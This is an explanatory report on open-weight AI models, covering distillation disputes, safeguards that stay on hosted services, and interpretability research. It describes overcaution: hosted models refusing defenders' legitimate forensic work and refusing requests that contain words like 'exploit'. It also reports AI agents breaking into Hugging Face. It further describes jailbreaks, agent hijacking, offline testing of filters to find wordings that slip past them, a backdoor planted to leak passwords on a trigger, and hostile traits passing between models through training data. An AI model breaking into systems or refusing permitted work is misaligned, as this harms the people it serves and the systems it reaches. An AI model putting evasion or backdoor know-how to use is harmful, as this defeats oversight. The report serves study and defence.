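In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected more than 13 million of these, Moonshot about 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and other technical traces. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who ran the accounts or how the companies used the answers.

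The case against DeepSeek looks the weakest by volume. DeepSeek's alleged share was about one per cent of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small Qwen model. A small, well-chosen set can still be useful, for example to grade a student model's attempts.

The three companies do not appear to have answered the February accusation in detail. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion that it trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In the longer version of its R1 paper, it wrote that the base model's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such answers deliberately. If so, a developer can distil a competitor's model to some extent just by training on web text.

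Companies also commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own large models that are cheaper to run, and DeepSeek published its distilled Qwen models for anyone to use. The dispute is about distilling closed models without permission, since their developers' terms usually forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Critics reply that those developers trained on other people's writing without asking.

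The accusations have affected American policy anyway. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Distillation is difficult to stop by closing accounts because, as Amodei conceded, a company can often identify the accounts only after they have collected a substantial amount of data (The Next Web, 2026).

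Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, separately accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but very few exploits. A model trained on them would become good at programming but remain mediocre at hacking.

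This explanation is plausible, but so are others. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, only five weeks before K3 appeared, so Fable's answers could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. Whatever caused the weakness, K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test about three months later.

### What passes to the student besides skill

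A student model learns whatever is in the teacher's answers, including their tone and any refusals. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up its confident style and produced less toxic text. Human raters liked the results, but the students gained little on tasks the examples didn't cover.

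Refusals can also be lost in distillation. A developer collecting examples of mathematics has no reason to include refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a student model's existing ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. Whether a student refuses therefore depends more on its developer's choice of data than on how safe the teacher was.

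Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through training data that doesn't mention it, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything except plain numbers, then fine-tuned an unmodified copy on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent afterwards.

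Harmful traits transferred in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about a tenth of the time.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes by a small amount d to acquire its trait. If J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about Jd. A student that takes a small step towards those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

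d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no further away. With different starting weights, the same change d would mean something else to the student, and the argument no longer holds.

A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers would therefore be unlikely to inherit Claude's hidden traits this way, though it could still copy anything visible in the text. The risk is greater within a family of models. Thousands of developers build on the same few open-weight models. If one of them distils a flawed version of Qwen into another copy of Qwen, checking the training text for signs of the flaw may not keep it out.

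### Catching up without copying

Closed developers also help competitors just by showing that something works, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and again with o1. OpenAI let o1's users see only summaries of the model's reasoning, which made the full text hard to collect for training. But the launch showed other laboratories that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had their own about four months later.

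Mythos Preview may be another case. Anthropic restricted access to it, so competitors would have struggled to collect many of its answers. They still learned from its announcement and AISI's published results that a language model could complete a 32-step network attack. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had comparable skills within six months. The evidence is inconclusive because Zhipu could have learned from other closed models in the meantime.

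Outsiders can't easily tell the two routes apart. Some models occasionally claim to be Claude or ChatGPT, which could come from distillation or from the many chatbot conversations on the web. The distinction matters to a company trying to protect its lead, because closing suspicious accounts can slow distillation but won't stop competitors who only needed to know that the result was possible.

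## Safeguards: what comes with the download and what stays on the provider's servers

A developer that matches a closed model's abilities may not have matched its protections, because most of those protections are outside the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the system-level safeguards around the hosted version, so the same weights can be much easier to misuse on a private computer than through a hosted service.

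### One request through a hosted model

When someone asks a hosted model to write malicious software, the provider first checks the account. It may require only an email address and a payment card for ordinary use, but it can require proof of identity before it unlocks the strongest hacking features.

The prompt then goes through an input filter, often a smaller model that scores how likely it is to be a request for forbidden help. If the score exceeds the provider's threshold, the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise the main model receives it and either answers or refuses. An output filter then scores the answer, which catches some requests that looked innocent until the model replied.

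Providers monitor for patterns across many messages. For example, a single question about scanning a network is ordinary, but five hundred in an hour about the same hospital would be suspicious. Staff review the most worrying cases and can close an account or report it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, some of them in ways that could support biological weapons development.

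| Step | What it does | In the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Establishes who is asking and what they may use | No |
| Input filter | Scores the prompt and blocks some requests | No |
| Model | Answers or refuses | Yes |
| Output filter | Scores the answer before the user sees it | No |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across many requests | No |
| Human review | Judges doubtful cases and closes accounts | No |

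A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch the filter on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable, but still useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, and for companies that want to build them into their products.

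### Why nobody can update or recall a copy

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Once Google or xAI knows about one, it can adjust a filter or replace the weights on its own servers, and every user's next request goes to the repaired version.

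The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and told Moonshot, but had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the case. Even if Moonshot had promptly published a better-protected version, it couldn't have replaced the copies people had already downloaded. Downloaded weights don't expire or update automatically, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the strongest reason to keep the old version.

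Some people who download a model also publish modified copies, which the original developer doesn't control. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one common name for versions altered to remove refusals.

Withdrawing a model can still help. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make the model fall out of use sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement should attract customers who always want the newest model, but it won't sway someone who finds the old one good enough.

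Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before they publish the weights. In August 2026, for example, Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Customers could already use the model through Zhipu's own service, so the company could still change the model or cut off users during those two weeks.

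The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better refusal training and how much from filters that can't be shipped in a model's weights.

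### What the built-in safeguards of GLM-5.2 refuse

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI examined the model-level safeguards of Zhipu's previous model. It downloaded the weights and ran them on government-controlled servers, without any filters that Zhipu might use on its hosted service. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on. The comparison shows what a user of each would encounter, but it can't separate the effects of well-trained weights from those of good filters.

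CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working exploits. Each task could run for up to 300 turns, and GLM-5.2 never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did but less often than other Chinese models.

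According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

GLM-5.2 seems to react much more to a request's stated purpose than to the work itself, which probably explains why SaferAI found no refusals and CAISI found many. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, whereas tasks on capability tests usually describe only the technical work. An attacker can easily leave the purpose out, so a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests gives little protection, even before anyone tampers with the weights. CAISI tested no tampered versions and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

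GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and none succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than it did against other open-weight models.

Resistance to hijacking is much more likely than refusals to survive in open-weight models. Malicious users want to remove refusals because they get in the way of harming others, but almost everyone who downloads a model will want to keep a safeguard that protects them from other people. They might still damage it by accident when they fine-tune the model for something else.

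### Filter models that anyone can download

An operator can start rebuilding the missing steps with open-weight models made for judging text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The operator sends each prompt to one of these models before the main model, and usually sends it the main model's answer as well.

Safety classifiers differ in how they handle rules. Llama Guard comes with a list of harm categories and labels each message safe or unsafe, naming the category for unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", which operators can treat as safe or unsafe depending on how strict they want to be. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy in ordinary language and can change it without retraining the model. Mistral's Shieldstral also takes plain-language rules and screens images as well as text.

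A filter model's weights carry safeguard knowledge, just as other models' weights carry capabilities. Its developer trained it on many examples that people or other models had labelled. The operator benefits from those judgements without seeing the examples or hiring anyone to label them.

The operator still has a lot to do. A Brazilian company that builds a legal assistant on Kimi K3 must decide what the assistant may discuss, since a criminal lawyer has good reasons to ask about fraud or violence. It must check that the filter works on Brazilian Portuguese and legal slang, and pay for the extra computing on every message. It must also decide what happens when the filter flags a message.

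Reviewing flagged messages can take a lot of work even when harmful requests are rare, because the filter also flags harmless ones. Suppose the company handles 100,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging one per cent of the rest. It will flag 18 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 34 hours of work a day.

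The company could raise the threshold so that the filter wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages. If it then catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones, staff have 114 messages to read, which takes under four hours, but six harmful ones get through instead of two. No setting is correct for every company. A large provider can choose one by studying its own usage records, but a new operator has to guess at first.

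Public claims about accuracy don't help much with this choice. Mistral says Shieldstral matches filter models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. That is useful to a company worried about computing costs, but it doesn't show how often any of these models would misclassify that company's messages. Uptake is even harder to judge, because download counts include people who only tried a filter once. A criminal running a model at home has no reason to install a filter.

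### The controls Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises it. The guidance lists 30 types of risk in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. Many of these risks also apply to closed models, but an organisation running an open-weight model may have to provide controls that the provider of a hosted model would normally handle.

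Most of the recommended controls, which include input and output filters, access restrictions, limits on request rates, and human oversight, are steps in the table of a hosted request. Microsoft and NVIDIA favour controls that an organisation can change quickly, because a developer may need a long time to retrain a model and distribute new weights after someone discovers a new form of misuse. The organisation also has to watch for news of such discoveries itself, and attackers may be reading the same announcements.

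The guidance also includes checking that the downloaded file matches the released model, a step that users of a hosted service rarely think about. Somebody may have altered the model before it arrived. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, so an altered copy may look fine in everyday use.

Microsoft and NVIDIA want organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking where a model came from before testing what it does. The developer signs the model file cryptographically, and anyone who downloads it can verify that it matches the original. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record that as an unresolved risk. Testing the model's answers is a poor substitute, because a tester who never triggers a hidden backdoor will see nothing wrong. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery,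 for example, hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models that made it hand over a software project's passwords and keys when it encountered a particular trigger.

A signature proves that the model file came unchanged from the developer, but it can't show that the developer trained the model carefully or honestly.

### Published rules and tests

Developers can also share their safety rules and the tests they use to apply them. Reflection AI published the definitions behind its risk ratings for Beam. In hacking, a "Limited" rating means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to existing threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A "Critical" rating means it contributes decisively to a catastrophic attack, or to a broad weakening of defences, in a way that existing open models and poorly protected frontier models could not. Reflection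 AI judged that Beam was about level with its open-weight competitors, and that it could assist capably with standard attacks but not operate independently.

Another developer could adopt those definitions. But they are based on marginal risk, so each powerful release makes them less strict, even if their wording stays the same. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would have added a great deal to existing threats in early 2026, but might add nothing after GLM-5.3's release.

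Zhipu published no safety framework at all for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

Test sets are easier to reuse. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines many of them to help people gather evidence under the EU AI Act's code of practice, and turns the results into letter grades. One set contains requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another contains requests for hacking help, and responses are scored from an outright refusal up to a complete answer with working code. A third covers harmful social and political requests from 34 countries and two centuries.

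The collection also includes legitimate security questions that a model should answer, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. But once the questions are published, a developer can train its model to refuse those exact harmful requests and similar ones, which raises the score without making the model much safer against a new approach.

A more basic difficulty is that most tests measure the model as released. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices largely suit closed models and don't account for risks specific to open weights. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and compares developers' practices against them. Of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and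 most met none.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, in which testers have the weights and can fine-tune them as an attacker would. It counts these audits and training-data filtering among the most important techniques for open-weight models. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss shows that at least one large company can do such fine-tuning before a release.

The RAND figure suggests that published test sets have spread much further than the practice of testing a model in the condition in which an attacker would use it. It doesn't prove that the other 36 families are dangerous, since some are probably too weak to worry about, and it predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Beam.

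### What providers keep private

Nobody outside a large provider can download its working safety system. The provider has its filters' thresholds, reports of jailbreaks it hasn't yet fixed, and the examples it used to train the filters, including real attacks. It also has instructions for reviewers, such as when to warn a customer and when to call the police. Some of the rest is tacit knowledge, such as an experienced reviewer's sense that a seemingly ordinary request is part of a larger plan.

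Providers have a good reason to keep much of this private. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can test thousands of wordings on their own computer, find one that scores below the threshold, and send only that one to the service. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the service itself, where each failure may alert the provider or get the attacker's account banned. Publishing the attack reports would be even worse, because they describe methods that worked.

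Open filter models also have this drawback. If an operator runs Llama Guard with its standard settings, any attacker can study the same filter. Changing the rules or the threshold, or training the filter further on private examples, helps somewhat, but then the operator, too, has to keep those changes secret.

When a provider keeps a safeguard secret, others can't copy or check it. Zhang describes the same problem with tests for dangerous misuse, where secrecy may stop hazardous information from spreading but makes it harder for outsiders to verify the tests' quality or compare findings across developers. A government that wants to know whether a filter works has to take the provider's word or negotiate access, and a small company that wants to run the same filter can't.

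Secrecy may also protect less than providers hope. Far.ai found its hundreds of jailbreaks in two closed models whose safeguards weren't public. Cryptographers dealt with a similar problem by assuming that an opponent knows the whole design and keeping only a short key secret, which they can change if it leaks. A filter has nothing quite like a key, because its mistakes come from everything it learned in training. If the filter leaks, the provider can't restore its protection by changing one number.

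People in the industry disagree about whether openness improves safeguards overall. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models increase transparency and "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". According to CBS News, Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely to him.

The companies' argument is well supported on finding flaws, because CAISI and many others could examine GLM-5.2 without permission, but it is weaker on fixing them. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, most honest users install the fix and are then safe. A fixed model protects its own users in the same way, but it doesn't protect other people from someone who keeps the old version.

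Providers can publish some details of a safeguard and withhold others. A provider could describe how it built a filter and report how many harmful and harmless requests the filter blocks, while keeping the examples and the current threshold private. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this for training-data filtering when they released their code and models but withheld the hazardous documents.

### When safeguards lock out the defenders

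Strong safeguards on hosted models have a drawback that became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. It wanted a language model to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the investigators first sent leading hosted models material full of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

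So the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen passwords and access keys in the log did not have to leave the company.

The incident doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing that they were. GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators partly because it will do technical hacking work without refusing. This is also what worried CAISI and SaferAI, and the model would have done the same work for the intruders.

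The problem extends beyond one emergency. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, studied how models respond to people defending computer systems and found that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defensive request when it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Defenders can hardly avoid such words, since they have to describe the attack they are trying to stop.

The model refused more often when told that the work was authorised. That may be because attackers also claim to have permission, and a model that has learned to treat the claim as a warning sign will also refuse people who make it honestly. A model cannot verify who is typing from a single conversation. An account check can verify this much better, but it is one of the safeguards that stay with the provider.

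Anthropic used that approach with Mythos Preview. It gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Vetting lets a provider relax its filters for a hospital's security team without relaxing them for everyone. But it takes time, and a company that applies during an attack will probably get an answer too late.

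Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Most organisations that criminals attack also lack engineers who could deploy a very large model during an emergency, as Hugging Face's could.

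## What outsiders learn by examining released weights

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers because the hosted models refused the work. Researchers often want a model's weights for another reason. A hosted service shows them little except the model's answers, but with the weights they can record what happens inside the model, train it further and see what changes, or repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model. They may then publish facts that the developer hadn't documented and perhaps didn't know.

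A lot of safety research needs only prompts. With enough questions, anyone can measure how often a model, open or closed, refuses requests, makes up facts or gives biased answers.

### How researchers use open and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed several hundred published papers to find out which research depends on the weights. For each of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, they examined up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract.

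Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. Some of these came up under more than one model family and are counted once for each, which brings the total to 258. The percentages below are shares of that 258 and add up to more than 100 because many papers did several things.

| What researchers did with the model | Share | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
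| Fine-tuned it | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examined its internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways, such as letting it handle longer texts | 16% | No |
| Continued its pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combined it with another model | 8% | No |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% | No |

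Research on closed models was much less varied. Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them only prompted the models. They had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service.

The contrast partly results from how the study selected papers. It left out papers whose researchers only prompted an open model, so it can't show how much research on open models needs the weights. It also sorted papers by what researchers did to a model and not by why, so it gives no count of safety research. Many of its examples are about making models better at chemistry or small enough for a phone. The sample is also old. GPT-2, from 2019, accounts for 49 of the 258 entries.

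Still, the study shows what a closed service withholds. In June 2025 OpenAI let customers upload up to 512 megabytes of fine-tuning data, choose one of three training methods and adjust a few settings. They could track three measures of progress but could not see what was changing inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit during the study, which shows that researchers who rely on a company's service also risk changes to it partway through a project.

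That limited access is enough for some questions. For example, Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 nano by fine-tuning copies of it and comparing the copies' answers.

Access to a model's internals helps people both defend and attack models. Miller and colleagues describe a group in Singapore that identified the layers most important to safety in Llama 2 and Mistral models, then edited those layers to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Another group used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80 per cent of the time.

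Supporters of openness expect the defensive uses to matter more. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists and argue that openness can improve safety partly by allowing independent scrutiny. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside Google's Gemma models, though they describe its benefits as long-term.

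### Looking inside a model with Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights.

The first step is to record the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process each token. McDougall and colleagues ran the Gemma models on text similar to their pretraining data and recorded activations at three points in each layer: the output of the part that brings in information from earlier tokens, the output of the part that then processes each token separately, and the running total that the layer passes to the next one.

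Like the weights, the raw activations are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many concepts. So the second step is to train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations in a more useful way. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, known as features, and rebuilds each list of activations from just a few of them. If x is the recorded list, the autoencoder calculates

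f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f contains the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. The function σ sets a feature to zero unless its strength passes a threshold. Training adjusts the thresholds and the W and b values to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list, and the second is a penalty for using many features. A larger λ produces shorter descriptions that are less accurate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar set of tools from Alibaba. For a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, the autoencoder represents each list of 4,096 activations with only 50 or 100 of about 65,000 available features.

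Researchers then have to work out what each feature responds to. They collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To check the description, they give it to a model along with a mixed set of passages and see whether the model can pick out the ones that activate the feature.

Finally, they strengthen or suppress the feature while the model is running, to test whether it affects the answers. In one of Alibaba's examples, a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. A feature associated with Chinese text was highly active, and when the researchers suppressed that feature, the model stopped mixing the languages.

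Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public website where people can explore safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 model without running anything themselves.

### How a model recognises what it doesn't know

The first Gemma Scope helped explain why models sometimes invent facts and sometimes say they don't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

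They then gave each feature a score for how well it separated the two groups:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to look for features that respond to unknown names. Some features worked well on all four kinds of name. One was active for the basketball player LeBron James, and another for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

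These features affected what the model did. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it slightly less likely to decline, and in one case the model made up facts about Wilson Brown.

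Someone using only a hosted version of the model could have seen it decline to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but couldn't have discovered its internal signal that the name was unfamiliar, or that strengthening a different feature could make it invent facts instead. A developer might be able to use the unfamiliarity signal to warn users about unreliable answers.

The features came from the base model, but they still worked in the version Google later trained to chat. Ferrando and colleagues therefore think chat training reused a mechanism the model already had.

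### The limits of these tools

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the original *Gemma Scope*, a set of sparse autoencoders for studying Gemma 2, because training such a set costs too much for most researchers outside industry. Outsiders also lack the training data. Google trained the second version on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, and Alibaba trained its own tools on in-house pretraining data. Outsiders therefore often study these models with tools that depend on data only the developer has.

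Researchers also haven't agreed on a reliable way to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder, according to McDougall and colleagues. The features never rebuild the activations perfectly, and a small dictionary can lack features that appear in a larger one.

Simpler methods sometimes work as well. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared ways of detecting deception in a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion weights. Detectors that used sparse features did no better overall than those that used plain activations, although sparse features helped in some tests where the model was under pressure to produce harmful answers.

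Even useful features can be hard to understand. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used features in a Llama model to defend it against jailbreaks. The highest-ranked feature often responded to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant, but the researchers could see no pattern in the next one.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority but hopes others will find them useful.

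### Mistakes that closed models invite

Researchers who only send prompts to a model can also reach wrong conclusions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with making inferences from closed models.

Providers may change the models they host. On a test of recognising prime numbers, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores varied by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. Providers don't always announce such changes, and they eventually retire old models. Neither of those versions of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

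The provider may also have put hidden components around the model, such as instructions added to the prompt, web search, a calculator or a filter on the answers. If a hosted service does well at arithmetic, the language model may be good at it or may be passing the sums to a calculator. Safety researchers face the same uncertainty, since a refusal could come from the model's training or from an external filter.

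The third problem is that closed services generally return only the model's text, not the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's answers fit the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water". Asking the model which word is more likely is a different test, because a model can't directly read its own probabilities.

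| What the researcher wants to establish | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| How well a particular model does it | Only in principle | Yes |
| Which of two models does it better | Only in principle | Yes |
| What inside the model produces the behaviour | No | Sometimes |

Open weights remove most of these problems. The file stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy, and researchers can run the language model on its own and see every probability and activation. They still need to report their hardware and software, because these can slightly change the results, and a large model may be too expensive for them to run. Renting access from a hosting company brings back some of the restrictions, as the British and American institutes found when hosting arrangements limited their tests of Kimi K3.

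Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining models. That would be too strict for much safety work, but they allow some exceptions. One instance of a hosted model giving someone dangerous instructions is enough to show that it can. Researchers who want to know how AI affects the public should also study the products people use, including their hidden filters, because results from a bare open-weight model wouldn't show those effects.

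### How far the findings apply to closed models

The strongest models are closed, so much of the value of this research depends on whether its findings also apply to them. Some do, including two that Miller and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning weakened the safety training of both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even harmless data had this effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both GPT-3 and the first Llama learned statements of the form "A is B" but failed to work out that B is A.

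Both results came from fine-tuning and prompting, which OpenAI's service allowed. Findings about a closed model's internals are harder to check, because only the developer can normally examine them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is a rare published study of such a model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet from 2024. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features related to unsafe code, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information, and showed that these features influenced the model's answers. They also warned that they hadn't shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

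This suggests that the method works on at least one large closed model, but a discovery about Gemma may not be true of Claude. A sparse autoencoder describes one layer of one model, so researchers can't simply look up its features in another. McDougall and colleagues adapted their autoencoders from the base version of a Gemma model to its chat version, but those two models are closely related.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this more directly with the "known" and "unknown" features. They found similar features in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, but the effects were weaker than in the 2-billion-weight model. Three models are too few to show whether the effects keep weakening as models grow, but the result suggests that the same mechanism can appear in models from different companies.

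Size is the most obvious difference between the models researchers can examine closely and the ones that worry governments. Most of the open models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion weights. The largest model that Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion, and Kimi K3 has 80 times as many. Anyone can download K3, but few university groups have the hardware to record its activations on a large amount of text, let alone train autoencoders for every layer.

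Differences in training can also keep a finding from carrying over to another model. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a model's internal workings can change abruptly even when its developer only adds more text from similar sources. Recent models also go through long reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which Gemma 2 never had. A finding from a small open model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a closed one, and usually only the closed model's developer can test it.

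### What the weights do not reveal

Researchers can see every number in an open-weight model but may know very little about its training data. None of the open models in the CSET study came with its pretraining data. Models sometimes recite text that was probably in their training data, as GLM-5.3 did with open-source code in Irregular's tests. Researchers can't use such recitations to list all the training data or to prove that a particular text wasn't in it.

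Without the training data, it is hard to tell whether a model solved a test or remembered the answers. It is also hard to trace a behaviour to its cause, which requires both the training data and copies of the model saved during training. This is why researchers still study weaker but more open models such as OLMo.

Outsiders also can't tell from the weights what a developer intended. If a model gives slanted answers about a political subject, its developer may have trained it to do so, or the slant may have come from ordinary web pages. The two could look alike inside the model. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately train its base model on answers from OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't check this from the weights either. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that a developer may have added specific fine-tuning for reasons outsiders can't see.

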